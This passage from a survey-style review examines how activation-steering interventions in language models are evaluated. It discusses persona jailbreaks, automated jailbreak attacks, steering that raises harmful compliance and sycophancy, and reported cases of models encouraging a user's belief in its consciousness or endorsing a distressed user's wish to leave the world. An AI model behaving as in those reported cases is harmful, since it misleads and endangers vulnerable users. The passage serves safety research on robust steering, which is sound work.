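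A separate experiment on two-turn conversations also gave a reason to expect this transfer. The further a model had moved from the assistant in its first reply, the more likely it was to answer a harmful question in its second. The correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52, partly because harmfulness also depends on which character the model adopts. An angel and a demon, for example, are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful replies.

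For practical use, the researchers proposed activation capping, which changes an activation only if it falls too far from the assistant:

h' = h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest value allowed for the activation's component along v. If τ is 10, a component of 12 stays as it is. For a component of 7, the minimum is −3, so the intervention adds 3 to bring it up to 10. The cap covered 8 neighbouring layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama. It cut harmful replies to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

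However, the researchers used the jailbreaks to help choose that configuration. They built the direction without the jailbreaks and took the candidate values for τ from the role-play replies, as percentiles of the replies' positions along the axis. But they picked the 25th percentile and the range of layers by comparing how much each option reduced harmful replies to the jailbreaks and how much it reduced capability. They report the reduction of nearly 60 per cent on the same evaluation. The 1,100 jailbreaks are thus a selection set for the cap, and the reduction would probably be smaller on a new set of persona attacks.

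Lu and colleagues also replayed several long conversations with the chosen cap. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's belief that it was becoming conscious. In another, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. The capped models responded more carefully, and Llama identified the signs of serious distress. These conversations are closer to a held-out test because they differ from the jailbreaks and the cap's setting was already fixed. But there were only a few, and the researchers reused the original user messages, so the user could not react to the improved replies.

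*The Assistant Axis* gives the cap's threshold, τ, as a fixed number for each layer. A later paper, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), reports that in the same layers of Qwen3-32B, thresholds set on English do not transfer to other languages. It measures where the model's normal state in a language lies relative to the English threshold. If that state is below the threshold, the cap alters ordinary replies even though the model has not left its usual character. If it is far above, the model could drift a long way before the cap has any effect.

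### A map fitted on harmless activations

A direction from one model cannot be used directly in another, because models represent information in different coordinates and their activations often have different numbers of dimensions. A developer might still want to transfer a direction, for example because a small model produces more examples of a failure than a large one. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) tested whether a map fitted only on harmless inputs could transfer directions between models.

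The researchers worked with models that can call tools to request actions such as changing a record or sending a message. A model may refuse in its text and request the harmful action anyway. In one scenario, a user asks the model to exclude job applicants who went to a public school or live in a poor neighbourhood. The researchers counted a reply as unsafe if it proposed a valid, consequential tool call that advanced the harmful request, regardless of the accompanying text.

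They divided 108 harmful scenarios into four sets and kept closely related requests, with all their translations, in the same set.

| Scenarios | Families of related requests | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 33 | The direction |
| 16 | 11 | The layer |
| 17 | 12 | The dose |
| 40 | 19 | Nothing: final test |

The last set is held out but not sealed, because the researchers had already used its 40 scenarios in screening. They had also looked at earlier final results before producing the current ones for the largest model, and they state that the new measurements are not an independent replication.

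To build a direction, they sampled four replies to each request in five languages and recorded the share that was unsafe. They then weighted the activation for each request by its unsafe share minus the average for that language. If the average is 25 per cent, a request with two unsafe replies out of four gets a weight of +0.25, and a request with none gets −0.25. The sum of the weighted activations points towards more unsafe calls, so subtracting it should make the model safer.

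They also built a second version of the direction, using labels from a copy of the model compressed to four bits per weight. Compression made two of the three small models less safe, which provided more failures to learn from. Qwen3.5-9B made unsafe calls in 28 of 700 replies, and its compressed copy did so in 56 of 699. The two versions were almost identical in every model, with cosine similarities of about 0.98.

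The map is where the harmless data come in. The researchers gave a small and a large model the same 1,024 benign inputs, recorded both sets of activations, and fitted a matrix W and a constant b so that

A_large ≈ W·A_small + b

A direction is a difference between two activations, so b cancels out and the direction d becomes Wd in the large model. For instance, if W turns (1, 0) into (2, 1) and (0, 1) into (0, 1), the direction (3, −3) becomes (6, 0). The researchers scaled the result back to length one, then used the dose to set its length. They fitted W without any harmful requests, chose the map's settings on another 512 benign inputs, and measured its error on 512 more.

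Harmful requests did influence the rest of the method. They supplied the direction in the small model and the labels for choosing a layer in the large one. The researchers also set the dose based on the large model's responses to 17 scenarios reserved for that purpose, and rejected any dose that lowered the score on a test of legitimate tool use by more than five percentage points. A developer would therefore still need harmful requests and access to the large model's activations to use this method.

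A map of this kind can carry only what varies in the harmless data. Before fitting it, the researchers reduced the activations to the 256 directions along which the harmless inputs differed most, so the map dropped any part of the unsafe-call direction that lay outside them. The share that lay within them, measured by squared length, was 24 per cent in Qwen, 42 per cent in Llama and 59 per cent in Ministral.

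The remainder still changed behaviour. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies on the 40 test scenarios. The researchers added the direction when the system prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests and subtracted it when the prompt did not, so the starting rates differ.

| From small to large model | Adding the direction | Subtracting the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | 0 → 76.0 | No dose selected |
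| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | 0.8 → 4.4 | 18.6 → 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 4.4 → 31.9 | 48.4 → 13.0 |

Qwen made no relevant calls in the scenarios used to choose the dose, so there were none to reduce. Accuracy on legitimate tool use changed by at most 2.2 points in the large models.

The right-hand column matters most for safety, and Llama's result there is large, but its size depends on which model judges the replies. Unsafe calls fell by 35 percentage points according to the main judge, a DeepSeek model, by 39 points according to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by 12 points according to Grok 4.5. The labels from Claude and Grok differed on 59 per cent of the replies that contained a candidate call, and no human checked the labels.

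A direction fitted in the large model itself often worked just as well as the mapped one. In Llama 70B, it lowered unsafe calls by 30 points, slightly less than the mapped direction. In Ministral 14B, it did better than the mapped direction at the same dose but worse at the dose selected for it. The map is therefore mainly useful to a developer who cannot collect enough failures from the large model.

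### Arabic and executed actions

The paper's abstract highlights a reduction of 21.95 percentage points in Arabic. This result comes from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, with a direction built from the compressed copy's labels, and does not involve the map. The construction data were in Portuguese, English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, and Arabic was not used to choose the layer or the dose either. The language was therefore held out, but the direction came from harmful requests.

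The test is small because only 11 of the 40 scenarios had an Arabic translation, which gave 44 replies before and after steering. The 95 per cent interval for the reduction runs from 3 to 44 points. Using the model's own labels instead of the compressed copy's gave a slightly larger estimate of 26 points, but its interval included zero. Ministral made too few unsafe calls in Arabic for the test to show a reduction.

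A broader comparison suggests that directions transfer only partly between languages. The researchers built a separate direction from each of the five languages and subtracted it in Llama-3.1-8B. On average, this lowered unsafe calls by 44 points in the same language and by 20 points in the others. Hindi was the extreme case, with a 40-point reduction from its own direction and a 5-point reduction from directions built from other languages.

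Bonás and colleagues then tested the small models on SODA, a benchmark of 400 tasks in which tools actually run in simulated environments. The main test had counted only proposed calls, some of which might have failed or had no effect. They kept the directions, layers and doses unchanged, but they had used SODA in earlier screening.

Subtracting the direction based on the compressed copy's labels lowered the share of tasks with a harmful executed action from 59.5 to 41.5 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. In Ministral-3-8B, the change from 33.25 to 32.75 per cent was indistinguishable from zero. Adding the direction clearly raised the share in the other two models, from 28.5 to 67.5 per cent in Qwen and from 33.25 to 51.25 per cent in Ministral. So the protective effect carried over to executed actions in one of the two models where the researchers could test it. They did not run SODA on the large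 models, so the mapped directions have only been tested on proposed calls.

### A safety direction or a willingness to call tools

The researchers compared their directions with matched random controls. In the large models, three random directions changed the rate of unsafe calls by at most 1.63 percentage points, far less than the mapped direction did in Llama.

The researchers also ran a control that was harder to beat, in which they shuffled the labels between families of requests. This kept the activations real but mostly broke their connection to unsafe behaviour. In Llama 70B, adding the resulting direction raised unsafe calls by 46.5 points, compared with 27.5 for the mapped direction at the same dose. Subtracting it lowered them by 17.6 points, about half as much as the mapped direction. Directions computed from these activations can evidently have strong effects even with the wrong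 labels, so beating random directions is a weak test.

The most informative control used a direction for whether the model called any tool, rather than whether the call was unsafe. The researchers built this direction from the same harmful requests, but counted harmless look-ups as well as harmful actions, without judging harm. Subtracting it in Llama-3.1-8B changed the rate of unsafe calls by the following amounts, in percentage points.

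| Direction | Change in unsafe calls |
|---|---|
| Unsafe calls, labels from the model itself | −26.5 |
| Unsafe calls, labels from the compressed copy | −25.1 |
| Any tool call | −28.1 |
| Three random directions | −3.7 to +2.7 |

The direction for calling any tool worked at least as well as the two supposed safety directions. It was also nearly identical to the one built from the model's own labels, with a cosine similarity of 0.995. This is probably because all the requests in the set were harmful, so most tool calls were harmful too, and the two ways of labelling hardly differed.

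The reduction in unsafe calls is still real, but it does not show that the direction represents harm. The direction may instead represent the model's tendency to act on requests. If so, subtracting it could also reduce legitimate actions, and only tests on harmless requests can detect this.

Steering barely reduced tool use on harmless requests. On 914 tasks that required a tool, Llama-3.1-8B made a call in 911 before steering and in 903 after it, and the number of correct calls fell from 834 to 811. But these tasks clearly need a tool call, so they would hardly reveal a general reluctance to act. Any such reluctance would be easier to see on harmless requests where the model hesitates, such as filtering job applicants by a qualification that the job really requires.

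In the larger models, the two kinds of direction are easier to tell apart, though the mapped direction does not always have the larger effect. Subtracting the any-call direction lowered unsafe calls by 28 points in Llama 70B, against 35 for the mapped direction, and by 10 points in Ministral 14B, against 8. The difference was clearest in Qwen 27B, where adding the any-call direction raised unsafe calls by 19 points and adding the mapped direction raised them by 76. The mapped direction must represent more than a general readiness to call tools in Qwen, but the researchers could not test whether it makes that model's behaviour safer.

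## Keeping development data and test data apart

Keeping test prompts out of the construction set is not enough to keep a test independent. For example, the persona jailbreaks still influenced which threshold Lu and colleagues chose for their cap.

### Two kinds of exposure

Design exposure occurs when a developer studies the failures on a test and changes the development data in response. Selection exposure occurs when a developer uses the test scores to choose between versions, for instance between two doses.

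Design exposure is harder to notice because it can happen without anyone copying a test prompt. Suppose a developer builds a vector to reduce over-refusal and tests it on 100 harmful requests. The model complies with 11 of them, nine of which ask for forged documents. The developer writes 30 new requests about forgery, adds them to the construction set with refusals as the desired replies, and builds a new vector. The model now refuses all nine. The failure rate on this test has fallen from 11 to 2 per cent, and the improvement on forgery may well be real. But the test could reveal only the weak spots it covered, and the developer has fixed the largest of them. The failure rate on 100 requests from someone else would probably be above 2 per cent.

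Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, document both kinds of exposure in training a Tamil chat model, a project unrelated to steering. They opened an early version to the public for four days and rebuilt their fine-tuning data around the failures they saw, so those conversations would now be a poor test of the new model. The released model chose the expected tool on all 25 prompts of a tool-calling test, but the team had used this test to select among saved versions of the model, and the tool descriptions appeared in the training data. Their main comparison is better evidence than this perfect score. It used 100 prompts that a native speaker wrote after the training data was final, and the team chose which version to test before it had answered any of them. An automated judge preferred the new model to the early one by a net 30 percentage points, with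 a 95 per cent interval from 14.5 to 45.

### Splitting by problem instead of by reply

A developer can avoid both kinds of exposure and still spoil the test by dividing the data in the wrong place. Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) disclose a clear case in *The Halt Vector*. They wanted a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model to stop thinking once it had the answer to a maths problem. They sampled eight replies to each of 83 problems, kept the correct ones, and found the point in each where the model settled on its answer. The direction is the mean activation after this point minus the mean before it.

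They then used AUROC to measure how well the direction separates late positions from early ones in held-out replies. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen late position scores higher than a randomly chosen early one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The direction reached 0.76 at layer 18.

However, they had split the data by reply, which put all 83 problems on both sides. The score of 0.76 is therefore for new replies to old problems, and Jayabahu and Adeleke expect the direction to score lower on new problems. Splitting by reply makes it almost certain that a problem will appear on both sides. If a coin toss decides where each of a problem's eight replies goes, the chance that all eight land on the same side is 1 in 128.

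In the same appendix, Jayabahu and Adeleke report that the direction did best at layer 6, with a score of 0.80. They note that this is the highest of 28 scores, all measured on the same held-out replies, so they don't compare it with scores at a layer fixed in advance. They also give 457 as both the number of replies used to build the direction and the number in the held-out sample, which leaves the size of the split unclear.

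A control direction built from conversations about a guessing game scored 0.78 on a stricter split, in which 34 of the game's 50 criteria appeared only in the construction data and the other 16 only in the held-out data. So the direction that controls stopping is, if anything, the less readable of the two. This doesn't weaken the paper's main claim, which is based on the effects of steering. After the researchers trained the steering effect into the model's weights, the model thought 20 to 24 per cent less on four maths benchmarks, with accuracy within about three points of the original model's.

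In safety data, the underlying harmful aim is the counterpart of a maths problem. Developers often multiply a few requests by paraphrasing them, translating them, wrapping them in jailbreak templates and sampling several replies. One request in five languages, with four templates and four replies each, becomes 80 rows, which all belong on the same side of the split. Some researchers call such a group a scenario family, as in the split Bonás and colleagues used for tool calls, and others call it an intent cluster.

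Public datasets contain groups of near-identical requests even before anyone adds variants. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, compared every pair of requests in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. They found that over 45 per cent of the requests had a near-identical partner at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11 per cent were unique, compared with nearly 94 per cent in a same-sized sample of school maths problems. A random split of AdvBench would therefore put close copies of many requests in both the development and test data.

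Clusters also affect scoring. Suppose a test has ten near-identical requests about credit-card theft and ten unrelated requests, and the steered model complies only with the ten about credit cards. The attack success rate is 50 per cent if every request counts equally, but 9 per cent if every cluster does, because the model failed in one cluster out of 11. The cluster figure is the better estimate of the share of different harmful aims the model complies with. Counting the ten copies as independent failures would also make the confidence interval too narrow.

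### How different the test data are

A clean split guarantees that the test items are new, but they may still closely resemble the development data. The table lists some ways test items can be new, roughly from the easiest to the hardest for an intervention to handle.

| What is new in the test | What the intervention can still rely on |
|---|---|
| Items from the same source | The source's topics, wording and labelling habits |
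| A different dataset on the same behaviour | The prompt format, and any items that the datasets share |
| A different prompt format, such as a new system prompt or a jailbreak | The way the model has to answer |
| Free text instead of multiple choice | The harmless subject matter |
| Harmful requests instead of harmless ones | Little, if the other features are new as well |

The order is approximate. An elaborate jailbreak, for example, can be harder to handle than a change from multiple choice to free text.

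Early work on steering vectors mostly tested them on new items from the same source as the data used to build them. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) also changed the prompts. They used the method of Panickssery and colleagues to build vectors from 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality, opinions or goals. For each dataset, they used 40 per cent of the questions for construction, 10 per cent for selection and 50 per cent for testing. The models were Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

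To measure the effect, they took the model's raw score for the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted its raw score for the other answer. They did this at seven values of the coefficient, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope, which they call steerability, is positive if the vector works as intended and negative if it does the opposite.

Even on new questions from the same dataset, the results varied widely. In several datasets, the vector shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions, which an average over the dataset would not show. Some of the variation was unrelated to the behaviour. The vectors often worked better when the desired answer was labelled A rather than B, or the reverse, although the researchers had balanced the labels in the data used to build the vectors.

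They then added text to the system prompt or the user's message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. To judge how well a vector v_A from one prompt setting worked in another setting B, they compared it with a vector v_B built in that setting:

relative steerability = s(v_A, B) / s(v_B, B)

Here s(v, B) is the slope that vector v produces in setting B. If the old vector produces a slope of 1.2 in the new setting and a vector built in that setting produces a slope of 1.6, the relative steerability is 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75.

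Vectors that worked well on the original prompts tended to work on the changed ones too, but their effect was weaker on average, especially in Qwen. They transferred better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly in both settings. This is discouraging for safety work, since developers most need an intervention to work when the model behaves differently from usual.

Tan and colleagues did not test free text or harmful requests, but their finding about answer labels suggests why moving from multiple-choice questions to free text is an obstacle. A vector that partly encodes a preference for the letter A can score well on multiple-choice questions, but that preference is useless when the model has to write a reply.

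### What stays fixed between development and test

Testing on new data is also not enough if the researcher refits the intervention to that data. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, steers models at a small set of internal locations, such as individual attention heads, each with its own direction and coefficient. The experiments differ in how much of this setup stays fixed for the test questions.

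In the multiple-choice experiments, each question has a second version in which the correct answer and a wrong answer swap places. The intervention should change the model's answer scores on one version to match its scores on the other. Zhang reports recovery, which is 1 if the scores move all the way to the target and 0 if they move no closer to it. In separate experiments, Zhang counts the runs that came close enough to the target to pass. The results for Qwen3-4B were as follows.

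| Fixed before the test | Refitted on the test questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Directions and coefficients | Recovery of 0.99 |
| Places and coefficients | Directions | 8 of 8 runs passed |
| Places, coefficients and directions | Nothing | Recovery of 0.02; 0 of 8 runs passed |

The pass counts are for two of the three methods that Zhang used to choose the places.

Only the bottom row tests a finished intervention. In the middle row, the researcher computes a new direction for every test question by comparing the question's activations with those of its twin. The twin contains the answer that the intervention is supposed to produce, and it isn't available when the model is in ordinary use. In the top row, the researcher also refits the coefficients, which uses even more information from the test.

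The refitted results can still help explain why an intervention fails. A recovery of 0.99 shows that the chosen places can control the answer, so the failure in the bottom row comes from the fixed directions and coefficients. Tan and colleagues use refitting the same way when they divide by the slope of a vector built in the new setting.

For refusal, the most safety-relevant behaviour in the study, no run passed with any of the three methods, even when the directions came from the test pairs. In the sentiment experiments, with everything fixed, average recovery was about 0.94 for two of the methods, but again no run passed, because errors on individual prompts were large and partly cancelled out in the average.

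These are small experiments by a single author, on models with up to four billion parameters. The pass counts for multiple choice, for instance, come from runs with 12 questions for fitting and 12 for evaluation. The difference between 0.99 and 0.02 is too large to be explained by the small sample, but other interventions might lose much less when frozen.

### Letting some safety data into development

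A developer who keeps all safety data out of development can claim that any good result on harmful requests is transfer from harmless data. But during development they would miss the harm from a vector like the compliance vector in *Steering Externalities*, where including harmful requests in the construction set partly repaired the harm. If the developer does use some harmful requests, they can claim only that protection learned on those requests extends to others, so the test has to use requests that differ from the ones in development.

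In *STR*, a preprint from September 2026, Yu, Liu and colleagues follow this plan with whole datasets. They steer models towards corrigibility, a preference for answers in which the model accepts correction or modification. Steering the original models this way makes harmful replies more likely. To prevent this, they replace the feed-forward network at the steering layer with a transcoder, a much wider network that imitates the original but has only a few features active at a time.

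They train the transcoder together with a temporary steering vector. The training minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L_target + L_protect + L_off

L_target is low when the steered model prefers corrigible answers. L_protect is low when the steered model responds to harmful requests as the unsteered original model does. L_off is low when the transcoder leaves the model's output unchanged while steering is off. After training, the researchers freeze the transcoder, discard the temporary vector and fit a new one with a standard method. This last step doesn't need to account for safety, because the transcoder has already learned to protect it. Strictly speaking, the result is a modified model with an activation intervention added.

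All harmful requests for training came from SALAD-Bench, a large public collection that also supplied a separate development split of 256 requests in 239 intent clusters. Yu and colleagues call this split both held-out and development data and do not list the choices it informed, so it is safer to treat it as a selection set. The final test used 1,073 requests in 481 clusters from HarmBench, AdvBench and StrongREJECT, three datasets not used in training or development.

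The table gives attack success rates in per cent for a vector that the researchers optimised only for corrigibility, with every cluster counting equally.

| Model | Requests | Unsteered | Steered, original layer | Steered, transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Development | 4.6 | 36.1 | 5.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Test | 11.4 | 42.5 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Development | 2.4 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Test | 17.2 | 20.4 | 15.4 |
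| Gemma-3-12B | Development | 3.1 | 29.3 | 3.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Test | 10.9 | 35.0 | 12.9 |

With the transcoder, the rate for Gemma-3-4B is 5.7 per cent on the development requests and 14.4 per cent on the test requests. Most of this difference arises because the unsteered model also does worse on the test requests, so it is fairer to compare how much steering adds to the rate. With the original layer, steering added 31.5 percentage points in development and 31.0 in the test. With the transcoder, it added 1.1 and 3.0 points, so the transcoder removed 96 per cent of this increase in development and 90 per cent in the test. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures are 98 and 92 per cent. The protection extends to the new datasets, but the development split alone would have slightly overstated it.

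Steering did little damage in Llama, so there was less to protect against. A difference-of-means vector gave broadly similar results in all three models. OPIUM, a steering method already designed to protect safety when fitting the vector, benefited greatly from the transcoder in the two Gemma models. In Llama, it gained only 0.9 points in the test, and the 95 per cent interval included zero.

The results of the corrigibility-only vector on each test dataset are below. Here every request counts equally, so averaging the figures does not give the pooled results above.

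| Model | Dataset | Unsteered | Steered, original layer | Steered, transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench (240 requests) | 25.4 | 53.9 | 29.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench (520) | 1.0 | 33.3 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | StrongREJECT (313) | 1.3 | 34.1 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 28.3 | 32.2 | 26.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 5.8 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | StrongREJECT | 3.5 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
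| Gemma-3-12B | HarmBench | 25.0 | 49.9 | 27.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | AdvBench | 1.7 | 12.6 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | StrongREJECT | 0.3 | 21.7 | 0.6 |

The transcoder helped on every dataset in every model. The high rates that remain on HarmBench mostly reflect weaknesses the models had before steering. If every request counted equally in the pooled test, the unsteered Gemma-3-4B would have an attack success rate of 6.5 per cent instead of 11.4, probably because AdvBench contains many similar requests, nearly all of which the model refuses.

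Part of the improvement may come from weaker steering. In the original Gemma-3-4B, the vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 77.1 to 79.7 per cent. With the transcoder, the vector raised it from 78.5 to 79.6 per cent, so its contribution fell from 2.6 points to 1.1. The test is strong on new datasets but does not cover new prompt formats. The researchers measured corrigibility only as a choice between two given answers, and they did not test harmful requests under jailbreak attacks.

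### Attacks that were not in the training data

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, made the opposite choice. They trained on several sources of harmful requests and tested on attacks that were not in the training data. Their method, CAST, corrects the steering vector and leaves the model unchanged. It removes one direction from the vector, as Li, Fastowski and colleagues did with the refusal direction in their audit, and scales the result back to the original length. But CAST searches for the direction whose removal best restores refusal of harmful requests. The corrected vector must still have nearly the same effect on the intended behaviour and must not make the model refuse more harmless requests.

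The training set included 1,844 harmful requests from SALAD-Bench, AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC23. Li and Kasneci left some of these requests unchanged and put the others into one of three fixed jailbreak templates. They also used 1,000 harmless requests that look harmful, and 800 to 900 prompts for each behaviour they steered towards: corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness.

The test used the requests in JailbreakBench, both plain and with six attacks. Three were the templates from training. The other three, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, are automated methods that search for a wording that gets the model to comply. The table shows how many percentage points steering added to the attack success rate under the three automated attacks, before and after the correction, averaged over the three behaviours.

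| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +5.6 → −10.5 | +16.2 → −19.2 | +5.5 → +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +16.9 → +0.7 | +36.7 → +2.5 | +8.0 → +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +12.4 → +1.9 | +14.3 → +0.1 | +8.2 → +1.5 |

The correction removed most or all of the damage from every unseen attack. In Qwen2.5-14B, it still worked somewhat better on the three training templates, where the corrected vector left the model no more vulnerable than it was without steering, and in one case 13.9 points less vulnerable. Under the three unseen attacks, the model was slightly more vulnerable than it was without steering. An evaluation that used only the training templates would have missed this difference.

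Li and Kasneci built their vectors from multiple-choice questions but also tested the intended behaviour in free text. The corrected vectors kept 88 per cent of the original effect in Qwen2.5-14B and slightly strengthened it in the other two models. Their evidence on this point goes further than that of Yu and colleagues.

The size of the safety gain is less certain because of how the researchers set the limit on changes to the intended behaviour. They chose the smallest tolerance that brought safety close to its original level, but their description of this choice does not specify which prompts they used to measure safety. If they used JailbreakBench, they chose the tolerance partly from its scores, so the test is not fully held out.

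CAST also needs a new search for every steering vector. Li and Kasneci tested a correction in Qwen2.5-7B that avoids this search. They averaged the directions they had found for the three behaviours and removed this average from a fourth vector, for sycophancy. The uncorrected sycophancy vector raised the average attack success rate by 10.6 points. Removing the average direction reduced this increase to 4.7 points, while removing a direction fitted to the sycophancy vector itself brought the rate 5.5 points below its original level. A developer therefore cannot assume that a correction tested on three vectors will fully correct another one.

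### Why separate benchmarks may not be independent

Both studies count a request as new if it comes from a dataset not used in development. But according to Golchin and Wetter, AdvBench and HarmBench served as seed data for several later public safety datasets, including StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. This affects the two studies differently.

Li and Kasneci used AdvBench as one of their training sources and tested on JailbreakBench, which is partly derived from AdvBench. They removed duplicates and any training prompts that might appear in the evaluation sets. This deals with exact copies, but they do not explain how similar two requests had to be to count as the same, so a reworded version of a test request could have stayed in the training set.

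Yu and colleagues trained only on SALAD-Bench, which is not one of their test sets. But SALAD-Bench also draws on older collections, two of which Li and Kasneci excluded because they found them unsuitable. The *STR* preprint describes no check for overlap between SALAD-Bench and the three test datasets. It groups the test requests into intent clusters, but the grouping would have to include the training requests too to show that no cluster appears in both the training and test data. The three test datasets are not fully independent of one another either, so good results on all three are weaker confirmation than they appear.

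Golchin and Wetter find that public datasets overuse conspicuous phrases such as "without getting caught", so an intervention can do well on several datasets by responding to the wording instead of the harm, even when the datasets share no requests.

Developers can limit overlap by pooling all the requests, grouping those with the same aim, and assigning each group to either the development set or the test set. There is no agreed similarity threshold for treating two requests as the same. In AdvBench, the share of requests with a close match rises from about 11 per cent at a threshold of 0.99 to about 89 per cent at 0.85. A developer could therefore report the test result at several thresholds, each time leaving out the test requests that have a match in the development data. If the attack success rate rises as the threshold is lowered, some of the apparent protection came from test requests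 that closely resembled the development data.

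## Measuring the intended effect together with the damage

Goyal and Daumé distinguish an intervention's efficacy, which is whether it changes the behaviour the developer wants to change, from its specificity, which is whether it leaves everything else alone. Of the 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks they reviewed, eight included a check on fluency or general ability, and two included a check on closely related behaviour, such as whether a model that refuses less still refuses harmful requests. None included a test of whether the model keeps this related behaviour when the prompts change.

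They therefore divide specificity into three kinds. General specificity means the model still writes fluently and does unrelated tasks as well as before. Control specificity means closely related behaviour stays the same on ordinary prompts. Robust specificity means this related behaviour also stays the same on a different kind of prompt, such as harmful requests combined with a jailbreak.

### A better headline and a less safe model

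The figures for one of their over-refusal vectors show how far these measurements can diverge. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and used its weights as the vector's direction. The desired examples were answers to harmless prompts and refusals of harmful ones, and the undesired ones were refusals of harmless prompts that look suspicious. All figures are percentages except fluency, which is a score where higher is better.

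| Outcome | Test | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | Suspicious-looking harmless prompts answered, same source as construction | 84 | 94 |
| Target behaviour | The same, different source | 43 | 75 |
| Harmful compliance | Harmful replies to plain harmful requests | 3 | 13 |
| Harmful compliance | Harmful replies to the requests with a jailbreak | 45 | 75 |
| Capability | MMLU questions correct | 55 | 55 |
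| Capability | School maths problems correct | 45 | 47 |
| Fluency | Score on replies to everyday prompts | −3.84 | −4.24 |

The vector achieves its intended effect very well, but it also makes the model much easier to misuse. The model now answers 75 per cent of a difficult set of harmless prompts, up from 43, and these prompts come from a source not used to construct the vector. Capability is intact, and the drop in fluency is not statistically significant. But the model also gives harmful replies to 13 per cent of plain harmful requests, up from 3, and to 75 per cent of jailbroken ones, up from 45. A developer who left out the two rows on harmful compliance would see only the favourable results and recommend the vector.

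All the rows have to come from the same frozen configuration. Otherwise a developer could report the efficacy of a strong dose with the safety of a weak one. Whether a row measures the intended effect or the damage also depends on the intervention. Over-refusal is the target here, but it is the most likely damage from a vector that strengthens refusal.

### Specificity under jailbreak attacks

Goyal and Daumé ran the same tests on five steering methods in four models. For the jailbreak test, they combined each of 100 harmful requests with each of 25 jailbreak prompts. This gives 2,500 inputs, but far fewer independent ones. The table shows the range of changes across the five methods, in percentage points.

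| Model | Harmless prompts answered, same source | Safe replies, plain harmful requests | Safe replies, with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4 to +10 | −10 to +1 | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +4 to +10 | −3 to +5 | −18 to −5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +16 to +32 | −8 to +1 | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +9 to +18 | +4 | −16 to −10 |

Control specificity fell significantly in only four of the 20 combinations, but robust specificity was lost in all of them. The paper gives the loss in Llama-3.1-8B as 35 to 55 per cent, relative to the unsteered model, which gave safe replies 55 per cent of the time.

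The vectors in these results were built or designed with harmful requests in mind. For four of the methods, Goyal and Daumé also built versions without harmful examples, and those did about equally well. In *Steering Externalities*, by contrast, a mixed construction set removed most of the vulnerability that steering had added under attack. Adding harmful examples is evidently not a dependable remedy. The method of Wang and colleagues, which removes the overlap with the refusal direction, gave a better balance than most but still lost 9 to 25 points under attack.

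In the recorded activations, harmful requests with a jailbreak already lie close to harmless ones, which suggests that the effects of jailbreaks and steering add up, as in the invented refusal score. The experiments cover only one target behaviour, in models of up to eight billion parameters, but the losses are consistent enough that an attack test belongs in any evaluation of a vector that reduces refusal.

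A small average change on plain requests can also hide larger changes in both directions. If steering makes the model refuse ten harmful requests it used to answer, and answer ten it used to refuse, the refusal rate stays the same. Counting repaired and broken decisions separately shows both changes.

### Side effects on distant behaviours

The related behaviour to check is obvious for an over-refusal vector, but it is harder to guess what a vector against bias or hallucination might disturb. In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) looked for side effects with 17 datasets in seven areas: harmful compliance, bias, hallucination, reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and social behaviour. Social behaviour includes flattering users, claiming human traits, favouring a brand and prolonging conversations.

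They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with five methods. Two of the methods remove a difference-of-means direction, and the other three add a direction. Each run aimed for more compliance with harmful requests, fewer hallucinations or less bias. The researchers then measured all the other areas and summarised the side effects in one number, which they call entanglement:

E = √( (1/n) · Σ (y'ᵢ − yᵢ)² )

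Here yᵢ and y'ᵢ are the scores on dataset i before and after steering, and n is the number of datasets outside the target area. For a vector that targets harmful compliance, n is 16. If one of the 16 scores falls by 20 points and the others stay the same, E is √(400/16) = 5. If all 16 scores improve by 5 points, E is also 5. E is useful for comparing methods, but a developer still needs the result for each dataset because E can hide a serious failure on one dataset and counts improvements as damage.

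Social behaviour and moral and political judgement changed most, whichever area the researchers steered. Steering towards harmful compliance consistently made the models more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations. It also caused severe damage on bias and moral judgement in Llama, but almost none in Qwen. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

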